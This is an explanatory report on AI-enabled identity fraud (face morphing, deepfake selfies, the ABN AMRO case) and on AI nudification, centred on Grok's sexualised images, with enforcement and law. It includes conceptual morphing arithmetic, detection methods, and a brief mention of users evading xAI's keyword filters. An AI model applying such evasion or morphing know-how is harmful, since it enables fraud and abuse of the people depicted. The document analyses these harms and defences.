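An uneven blend is less useful. If a has a weight of 70% and b has 30%, the similarities are 0.92 and 0.39, and the second person fails the check. If an applicant favors their own face in the blend to convince the passport officer, the accomplice may no longer match it. Blending is easier when the two people already look alike. If their similarity is 0.3, the midpoint scores 0.81 with each.

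Real morphs usually match each person less closely than this arithmetic suggests. Software usually blends pixels, and a recognition network is nonlinear, so the embedding of a blended picture need not lie at the midpoint of the two embeddings. Double contours around the jaw, or hair from only one of the two people, can move it further away. If the morph's embedding has a similarity of 0.8 to the midpoint, and the deviation is unrelated to either person, its similarity to each of them falls to 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57.

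The border camera takes a new picture years later and in different light. If the new picture has a similarity of 0.7 to the photograph that went into the morph, its expected score against the morph is about 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.40, right at the threshold. Printing and scanning can lower this score further. Recognition systems differ in their embeddings and thresholds, so a morph that passes at one border may fail at another.

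The US standards institute NIST tests two kinds of morph detector. The first examines a single portrait for traces of blending. In NIST's tests, such detectors can do well on morphs from software represented in their training data but much worse on morphs from unfamiliar software, just as general detectors do worse on images from new generators. The second kind also uses a trusted photograph of the person who presents the document, which makes it less dependent on traces from particular software. In the idealised case, subtracting the trusted photograph's embedding a from the scaled morph embedding √2m would give the accomplice's embedding, b. Real embeddings are too noisy for this to work, but a score that is unusually low for a genuine document can still justify a closer look.

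### The ABN AMRO accounts

Prosecutors told a court in Amsterdam in March 2026 that a Dutch man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had sent copies in reply to an advertisement for a flat. For the selfies in the applications, the man used altered pictures of his own face. The bank began to investigate after one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man.

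The defendant told the court he knew nothing about deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had made the pictures by controlling his computer remotely. Investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. In June the Dutch broadcaster RTL reported that he had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison (van Dijke, 2026, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*).

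Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an account of the case by a company that sells security training, says the court suspended six months of the sentence. It describes the selfies as blends of the man's features with the portrait in each document. This was the reverse of passport fraud with a morph, because the documents belonged to real people and the blended face was in the selfie. Public reports do not establish whether he showed the pictures to a camera or injected them. The software accepted selfies that a human reviewer could see were wrong, because a similarity score does not separately check that a woman's document is matched with a woman's face.

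People other than those whose documents he used may also have been victims. According to Brightside, investigators linked the accounts to criminals who phone people, pretend to work for their bank and persuade them to transfer money. Such criminals can use a bank account in someone else's name to receive the money.

Brightside also describes a group in Hong Kong that combined its members' faces with the portraits on 21 stolen identity cards. The group made 44 applications for bank accounts, about 30 of which succeeded, and police arrested eight people in April 2025. These cases show that the method has worked at real banks, but not how often it works, because police and courts see only fraud that has been discovered.

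### What the vendors' figures count

Most statistics on the subject come from companies that sell identity checks. Persona (2026), one of the more informative, analysed about 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its checks for reasons related to fraud:

| How the false selfie arrived | Without AI content | With AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
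| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

Fewer than a quarter of the failed selfies contained AI-generated or AI-altered material. Even attackers who injected video used recordings of real people about three times as often as AI content. Persona says many of those people had been tricked into recording themselves, or had accepted payment without fully understanding what they were doing. A stolen or purchased video of a real face has none of the traces used to detect generated faces.

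The table counts attempts, including repeated ones by the same person, and Persona reports that some groups use automated programs to make hundreds of thousands of them. Persona's customers also set different thresholds, so the same selfie might fail at one company and pass at another. The table's most important limitation is that it leaves out successful fraud. Suppose a system catches 99% of 1,000 crude attempts and 20% of 100 sophisticated ones. It records 990 crude attempts and 20 sophisticated ones. Sophisticated attempts then make up only 2% of the attempts it records, but 80 of the 90 that succeed.

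Growth figures are equally hard to interpret. If a vendor's customers run twice as many checks as a year ago and its software now catches 75% of attacks instead of 50%, the number of attacks it catches triples, even if the attack rate per check has not changed. Fraud rates also depend on the mix of customers. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts identity fraud at 22.49% of verifications for cryptocurrency businesses in the first half of the year. That figure covers only Shufti's checks for one risky sector and is unlikely to apply to the general public or to banks.

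Vendors also use words such as "deepfake" differently. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud, according to *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026). Shared definitions would make it easier to compare two companies' reports, though each report would still include only the attempts that the company's own systems caught.

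### Checking the camera as well as the face

Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, expects defence against deepfakes to shift from human judgement to infrastructure, such as cryptographic signatures on media (2025). In an identity check, that infrastructure includes ways to check that the video came from a real camera. Persona found that 82% of injection attacks used software that imitates a camera. A verification app can look for such software, or for signs that it is running on a simulated or modified phone.

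A phone's movement can also help show whether a selfie is genuine. A handheld phone shakes slightly, and its motion sensors record this during the selfie. A phone on a stand may be too still, and a simulated phone may produce no motion data or data that doesn't match the video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* introduces a public dataset for testing this idea. The dataset imitates attacks with stationary phones and time-shifted recordings, so performance on real injection attacks has not yet been measured.

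Separate standards cover the two kinds of attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3, which Persona's *Selfie liveness detection* mentions, describes how to test detection of presentation attacks, and the European specification CEN/TS 18099 does the same for injection attacks. The European standard ETSI TS 119 461 requires independent tests of injection detection for identity checks in trust services, such as those issuing electronic signatures. In November 2026 Persona (2026) announced that its Android software had passed at the top level of CEN/TS 18099. Such a certificate is better evidence than a vendor's own statistics, but it covers only one product and the attacks the testers tried.

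The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks to cover deepfakes and AI-generated documents, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

### Protecting the reference portrait

Injection detection cannot catch a morph in a genuine passport, because a real person is in front of the camera. The most direct remedy is live enrolment, in which the passport office takes the photograph itself, so the applicant cannot submit a blended picture. But passports with older photographs remain in use until they expire, and a country cannot control how other countries enrol their citizens.

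Reading a passport's chip can reveal that a forger has replaced the portrait. The chip holds a copy of the original portrait, and the issuing country signs the data, so a forger cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. Requiring the chip would also make copies of documents much harder to use, since a photograph of a passport has no chip to read. But *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* notes that many remote checks cannot read chips. The signature is also valid on a passport issued with a morph, because the government signed the blended portrait along with the rest of the data.

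### Checks beyond the face

When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by selfie in 2015, it also asked applicants to transfer €0.01 from another account, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. Such a payment can link the applicant to an account that another bank has already checked. A fraudster with only a photograph of someone's passport would also need control of such an account. Banks can also check the device's history, limit the number of attempts and monitor how a new account is used.

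Comparing applicants with one another can reveal what a single check misses. Suppose that each of the man's selfies was an equal blend of his own embedding f and a victim's embedding, v₁ or v₂, all with length 1 and unrelated to one another. Two of these selfies would have a similarity of

(f + v₁) · (f + v₂)/(√2 × √2) = f · f/2 = 0.5,

which is above the threshold of 0.4. The 46 supposedly different customers could therefore have matched each other. In practice, a bank with a million customers would need a much stricter threshold for such a search, because some strangers resemble each other by chance. It would also have to justify searching the faces of all its honest customers.

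Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, reports that NIST, Congress and the Treasury are all advancing identity systems that rely less on pictures of documents. In a typical design, a government signs a digital credential and the holder's phone proves that it has the matching secret key. A bank then verifies signatures instead of judging whether two pictures look alike, so a realistic fake face doesn't help a forger pass that check. However, the government must still verify the applicant's identity before signing, and anyone who deceives it with a fake face at that stage will receive a genuine credential.

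## How are image generators used to make sexual images of real people?

Nudification means generating a nude or sexual image of a real person from an ordinary photograph. The generator keeps the face, the hair and often the background, and replaces the clothes with a body that matches the pose, skin tone and lighting. It has learned what nude bodies look like from pictures of other people.

A photograph of someone in a coat shows only a rough outline of the body and none of the skin underneath. The generated body is a statistical guess, like the far side of a face in Blanz and Vetter's 3D model, and different random noise produces a different body. The picture therefore doesn't reveal the person's real body, but friends and classmates recognise the face, and most of them cannot know that the body is wrong. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning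 X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) treats such a picture as the person's personal information, even though it is false, because it appears to be about them.

### From celebrity videos to paid services

The first deepfakes, in 2017, put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography.

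In June 2019, an anonymous developer released DeepNude, a program that generated a nude image of a person from one photograph, whereas early face swaps had needed hundreds. The program was trained on pictures of women and gave men women's bodies too, which shows how little the output depended on the person in the photograph. The developer withdrew it within days of the first press report, but copies continued to circulate. A year later, the company Sensity (formerly Deeptrace) found a chat service whose users had publicly shared generated nudes of about 100,000 women. In a poll of the service's users, most said they were interested in women they knew rather than celebrities.

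Websites then turned nudification into a business. They typically offer a few free pictures to anyone with an email address and charge for more (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Even children can use them. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in 2025 and estimated that together they had 18.5 million visitors a month.

General-purpose image generators can also make sexual images of real people unless their developers prevent it, and their users don't have to look for a disreputable website.

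### What users of Grok could do

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), gained an image generator in August 2024. By about April 2025, people on Musk's social network X could tag Grok's public account under a post and ask it to edit a picture. A new model in July 2025 was better at preserving the original face. On 23 and 24 December 2025, the company added an edit button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted.

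The button led to Grok's own website, where the result stayed private unless the user shared it. The public account instead posted each edited picture as a reply in the thread. A woman who had uploaded a holiday photograph could find a sexualised version of herself directly underneath, visible to everyone who followed the conversation. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, most of the reported abuse involved this account.

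The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December. That day, the account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls it estimated to be between 12 and 16. A European Commission spokesman told reporters that Grok had produced such output before (Fortune, 2026). Three days after the apology, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests multiplied.

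### Counting the pictures

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's public account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

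The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a broader estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted from 29 December to 8 January, and classified them with the help of an AI tool. The counts, which appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, were 12,995 sexualised pictures, of which 101 probably showed children. Each picture in the sample represents about 231 others, so the estimated totals are

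12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million and 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300.

The sample is so large that chance barely affects the first total, but the second depends on only 101 pictures. The standard error of that count is about √101, or 10, so the second total could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the tool made no mistakes.

The estimate depends more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. CCDH included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as those in sexual positions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not examine the prompts. The total therefore also includes images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. Three million is an estimate of all sexualised images, many of which were not nudes, rather than of non-consensual ones.

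For the same reason, the estimate for children is not a count of illegal images. Vergnolle (2026) overstates the evidence in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* by writing of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is an extrapolation, and some of the pictures may not meet a legal definition.

A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. Multiplying that share by CCDH's total would not give a reliable number of victims, because the share comes from a small collection of requests and one person may appear in many pictures.

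*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the peak. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people looked like women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger (AI Forensics, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). That share is four times the one CCDH reported for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes.

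The targets included singers, actresses, politicians and ordinary users of X. CCDH's sample contained a schoolgirl's selfie that someone had altered to show her in a bikini. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Its videos took more work and were often more explicit than Grok's pictures, so the two totals measure different things. However, people had to seek out the forum, whereas Grok published its pictures on a major social network.

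### How far the restrictions worked

On 8 January X limited image generation through the public account to paying users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general later argued that this only made the abuse profitable. Still, Conger and colleagues found that the limit greatly reduced the number of images. In a new sample from 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in nearly 10% of images, down from 53%. X then announced that the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothes. After that, the account did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

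The company told Canada's commissioner that it had extended the same safeguards to Grok's app and website on 14 January. Eight days later, however, Conger and colleagues reported that both still let users generate sexual content in private.

Nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, so not all large image generators had this weakness.

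In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit generated content still on the platform. The company says that it acted promptly, suspends offending accounts and reports them to the police.

### What the regulators found

Canada's privacy commissioner issued the most detailed official finding on 11 June 2026, concluding that X and xAI needed the express consent of people pictured in sexual images made with Grok and had no process for obtaining it. The commissioner also found that the harm of allowing such images clearly outweighed any benefit. The companies had argued that users determine what Grok generates, bear the main responsibility for it, and use the tool for personal and artistic purposes. The commissioner rejected this argument because the companies built, hosted and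 offered the tool as a business.

Much of the report concerns what the companies did before release. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. It did not examine the public account separately because it regarded the account as just another way to reach existing functions, and so overlooked that each picture would be published automatically. The company also expected limits on anonymous use to deter abusers, but did not consider that many ordinary users might join in.

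The commissioner judged the response slow because the main technical restrictions came more than ten days after the companies learned of the problem. X said its measures had roughly halved violations but did not give the starting number. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. This is a poor measure of the total because it counts only posts that people in one country reported and X removed. xAI said it could not reliably estimate the number for its own app and website.

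The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend the image generator. They agreed to annual outside audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. They also said they had improved the detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. The commissioner called the safeguards encouraging but unproven, and recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved.

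Other inquiries have taken longer. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened one into X on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the inquiry as open, with no provisional finding, on 14 October. The inquiry does not cover the standalone Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not apply to that form of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The European Commission opened its own inquiry two weeks after Ofcom, as announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and it was still pending in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok.

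Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and to treat words such as "girl" as not necessarily meaning a minor. No court has ruled on these claims.

### How many people are affected?

A count of images doesn't show how many people they depict, so researchers also use surveys. The results vary widely with the question asked. Flynn, Powell and colleagues, in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022), asked about any digitally altered sexual image, including crude montages, while Umbach, Henry and colleagues, in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), asked about "deepfake pornography". Two American organisations surveyed young people, the child-protection group Thorn for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and the Center for Democracy and Technology for *In Deep Trouble* (2024).

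| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand | Someone made, shared or threatened to share an altered sexual image of them | 14.1% |
| Umbach and colleagues | More than 16,000 adults in ten countries | Being the subject of deepfake pornography | 2.2% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the US | Being the subject of a deepfake nude | About 6% |
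| Thorn | The same people | Knowing someone who had been | About 13% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | US high school students | Having heard of such an image of someone connected with their school in the past school year | 15% |

The last figure is the easiest to misread. If 150 of a school's 1,000 students hear about a picture of one classmate, 15% of the students know of a case, but only 0.1% are victims. Self-reports can also miss victims, because many people never learn that a picture of them exists. All of these surveys were done before the Grok episode, so none measures how much general-purpose chatbots have added to the problem.

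Some surveys have found no large difference in how often women and men are targeted, but collections of the images show mostly women. The adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined also mostly depict women.

### Generated images of child abuse

AI-generated child sexual abuse material includes altered photographs of real children, new images of children who appear in earlier recordings of abuse, and pictures of children who don't exist. Published totals rarely separate these categories. The totals are also hard to compare because they may count reports, images or children, and one report can contain many images, while one child can appear in thousands.

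In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material and has it removed, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. In 2025 the IWF confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before. These are minimum figures because the IWF counts only what it finds, and they do not show how many real children the material depicts.

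The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports mostly from technology companies. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to about 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The last increase is misleading because it includes many reports of images that might have been used to train a model, rather than images a model produced. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned material collected for training AI and reported suspected matches with known abuse images. Amazon also said it had set its matching threshold low, which produced many false alarms.

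### Harm to the people pictured

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists damage to reputation, psychological harm, lost jobs, bullying, grooming and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. A fake picture can cause all of these harms. A blackmailer can use any picture that the victim's family or employer might believe is real, or that would humiliate the victim even if they did not believe it.

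Flynn and colleagues also interviewed victims of image-based abuse, and their accounts suggest that altered pictures can cause much the same distress as authentic ones. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Researchers can learn from interviews how the harm arises, but to measure how common or lasting it is, they would need to follow victims over time and compare them with similar people who were not victims.

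Victims also have little control over copies. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct URL.

### Preventing the images

Developers can start by removing child abuse images from the training data. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel found 3,226 suspected child abuse images listed in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links used to train Stable Diffusion. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, and the collection's makers later published a cleaned version. But removing abuse images alone is not enough, because a model that can generate both children and adult nudity may be able to combine them. Developers can also filter out adult nudity, as they did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but people who wanted to generate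 nudity could keep using the previous version.

A hosted service can also refuse requests. In the Reuters test, three large competitors turned down prompts that Grok accepted, which is good evidence that refusals make a difference. Köver notes that users can still get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google. Filters that look for particular words are especially weak. xAI's classifiers checked for words such as "child", but users avoided its safeguards with harmless-sounding terms.

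A classifier can inspect the finished image regardless of how the user worded the request. OpenAI combines such a classifier with checks on the request, and its tests suggest that together they provide most of the protection against sexual content. Consent is the hardest thing to judge because it is not visible in the image. A service that cannot verify consent can refuse all sexualised edits of real people, but this also means refusing some users who ask for pictures of themselves.

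App stores, advertisers and payment companies can make specialised services harder to find and less profitable. Apple and Google had removed other nudification apps, but they did not remove Grok or X during the January episode, even though 28 women's and advocacy groups asked them to act. Ads for these services also still reach users. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes. In 2025, Meta sued one advertiser that had repeatedly evaded Meta's review.

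Hosting companies may have more influence. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites it examined used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare. The large deepfake forum closed in 2025, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Operators can move to less scrupulous suppliers, but they lose time and visitors when they do.

Hash matching limits the spread of pictures that someone has already identified. Unlike the cryptographic hashes in provenance records, these hashes change only slightly when a picture changes slightly. A platform might treat two 64-bit hashes as a match if they differ in at most 10 bits, which allows for compression or resizing. Adults can submit hashes of their intimate images through StopNCII, and people pictured when they were under 18 can use NCMEC's Take It Down. Both services compute the hash on the person's own device, so the picture never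 leaves it. xAI also used lists of known child abuse images, but a newly generated picture isn't on any list, and each new version has a new hash.

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids most of these measures, and an adapter can restore what the developer filtered out of the training data. Hosting sites can delete adapters that depict real people, and once a picture circulates, platforms can detect copies by matching hashes. Neither measure affects a picture that its maker keeps on a computer or sends directly to the victim.

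## What does the law forbid, and is it enforced?

Opening a bank account with a synthetic face is fraud, which prosecutors can charge under older laws. Existing law covered synthetic sexual images of real people less well, because many laws on intimate images dealt only with real photographs. The newer rules differ in whether they cover making an image, sharing it, hosting it, supplying the tool, or using another person's likeness for any purpose.

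### Making the image

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate image of another adult without consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a comparison of national laws written for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that the maker must act intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable belief that the person consented. According to the solicitor Holder, a "purported intimate image", the Act's term, must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, appear to show an adult, and show the person in an intimate state.

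Asking someone else to make the image is a separate offence. According to *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, published in Solicitors Journal before the offences became law, a person can make a request without words. For example, a user makes a request by uploading a classmate's picture after a stranger in a chat group offers to make nude images of anyone whose photograph he receives. Only a magistrates' court can try the two offences, and the article gave the maximum sentence as six months in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

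South Korea is much stricter. Bailie reports maximum sentences of seven years for creating a sexually explicit deepfake and three years for possessing, buying, saving or watching one. Scotland recently held a consultation on offences similar to those in England. The main US federal law does not punish someone who makes an image of an adult but keeps it private.

A ban on making images is hard to enforce because the victim may never learn that the picture exists. Even when a picture surfaces, anonymous accounts, data held by platforms and national borders can hinder an investigation, as IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes for images made with Grok. Hosted generators keep records. US police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC, according to a July 2026 Techdirt post by Masnick.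 An open-weight model run on a home computer generates no such reports. xAI, which faces lawsuits over such images, has itself sued a user.

### Sharing it

The US law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which is unrelated to NCMEC's hash service of the same name. It covers real intimate pictures and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of an identifiable person, made or altered by technical means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. The person shown may be identifiable by their face or by another feature, such as a birthmark.

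To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that:

- the person knowingly published it online without the subject's consent
- the subject had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm.

Consent to the creation of an image doesn't count as consent to its publication. If the subject is a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove harm or lack of consent, but they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence for publication is two years if the subject is an adult and three years if the subject is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months for threats involving adults and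 30 months for those involving minors, so the law can apply to sextortion before any picture appears online.

The definition leaves a gap. A crude montage that fools nobody is not a digital forgery, although it can still humiliate the person shown.

Britain criminalised sharing intimate deepfakes before it criminalised creating them. Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?* explains that the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images that are likely to cause serious harm.

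In April 2026, a man in Ohio pleaded guilty in the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. In 2025, an Australian court ordered a man to pay a civil penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of well-known women. Under Australia's newer criminal law, sending such material carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made it.

### Forty-eight hours to remove it

Convicting the person who posted a picture does not take it offline. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has therefore also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request:

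1. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request. It must say where the picture is, state a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual, and give contact details.
2. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

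The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. It does not apply to email or broadband providers, or to most sites that choose their own content.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. In September it told victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had not removed a picture or responded within 48 hours. Neither step shows how often platforms meet the deadline, and the Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse.

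Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures, and the Act does give them an incentive to do so. A platform that wrongly keeps a picture up risks a penalty, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims. The Act gives posters no procedure for getting a picture restored and sets no specific penalty for false requests. A politician could, for example, try to use it against an embarrassing but newsworthy photograph. The Act does have some safeguards, since a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and the immunity covers only removals based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent. A slower procedure with a hearing would protect lawful pictures better but would leave abusive ones online while they spread. Without figures on removals, nobody can say how often either error occurs.

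The procedure also puts much of the work on victims. Someone whose picture is on ten platforms has to find it and send ten requests. If the abuser generates a slightly different picture, the victim has to send a new request because it is not an identical copy.

British law puts more of this burden on platforms, which must act to prevent users from encountering such content, according to Lawtons. In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom proposed stricter rules on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. The rules are still proposals and would carry fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue (IBTimes UK, *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, 2026).

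### Supplying the tool

One nudification service can have many thousands of users, so closing it may prevent more images than prosecuting users one by one. Before 2026, authorities mostly had to rely on laws written for other purposes. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under consumer protection law in 2024, and about ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California by mid-2025. Ofcom fined the operator of another site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages rather than for producing the images.

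In Britain, *Purported intimate image generators*, a section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything for use as a purported intimate image generator. A separate offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images, as the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains. Police received guidance on the first offence only on 15 October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), so it is too early to judge the results.

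In the United States, a ban on tools must also satisfy the constitutional protection of free speech. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick thinks people should shun both nudification apps and Grok's undressing feature, but argues the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. A narrower law can answer part of this objection by covering only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented.

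### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

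A provider may not offer a system in the EU in either of two cases:

1. The system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Nudification apps fall under the first case. The second extends the ban to general-purpose generators such as those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and generated images, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely, even when users try foreseeable workarounds.

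The Regulation sets no maximum failure rate. If testers wrote 1,000 prompts designed to get past the safeguards and 10 produced a prohibited picture, a regulator would have to decide whether 1% is low enough and whether the provider responded properly once it learned of the failures.

Much of what Grok's users made would fall outside the ban on images of adults. "Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, and the Regulation's explanatory recitals exclude partially nude pictures that do not reveal them. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini is therefore not covered, even if it is humiliating, unless it shows sexually explicit activity. The US definition of an intimate image also depends on exposed body parts or sexual conduct. British law is somewhat broader, since a person wearing only underwear can be in an "intimate state".

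Consensual images remain legal, but a service intended to make them needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. The law also allows edits that do not increase nudity or change the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

Organisations and professionals break the rule on use only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, so accidental output does not count. The AI Act exempts purely personal use, so national criminal law applies instead to a teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph. The company that supplied the app is still subject to the ban.

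### Who enforces the EU ban?

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban against most providers. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, according to Köver. The European Commission's AI Office also enforces the ban, though Köver describes it as a coordinator. The Regulation gives it exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok appears to fall into both categories. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

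Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, but a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the product may be a greater threat to the smaller business than the fine.

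No fines had been announced in the first days of the ban. The Commission first acted under another law, the Digital Services Act. On 2 December, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

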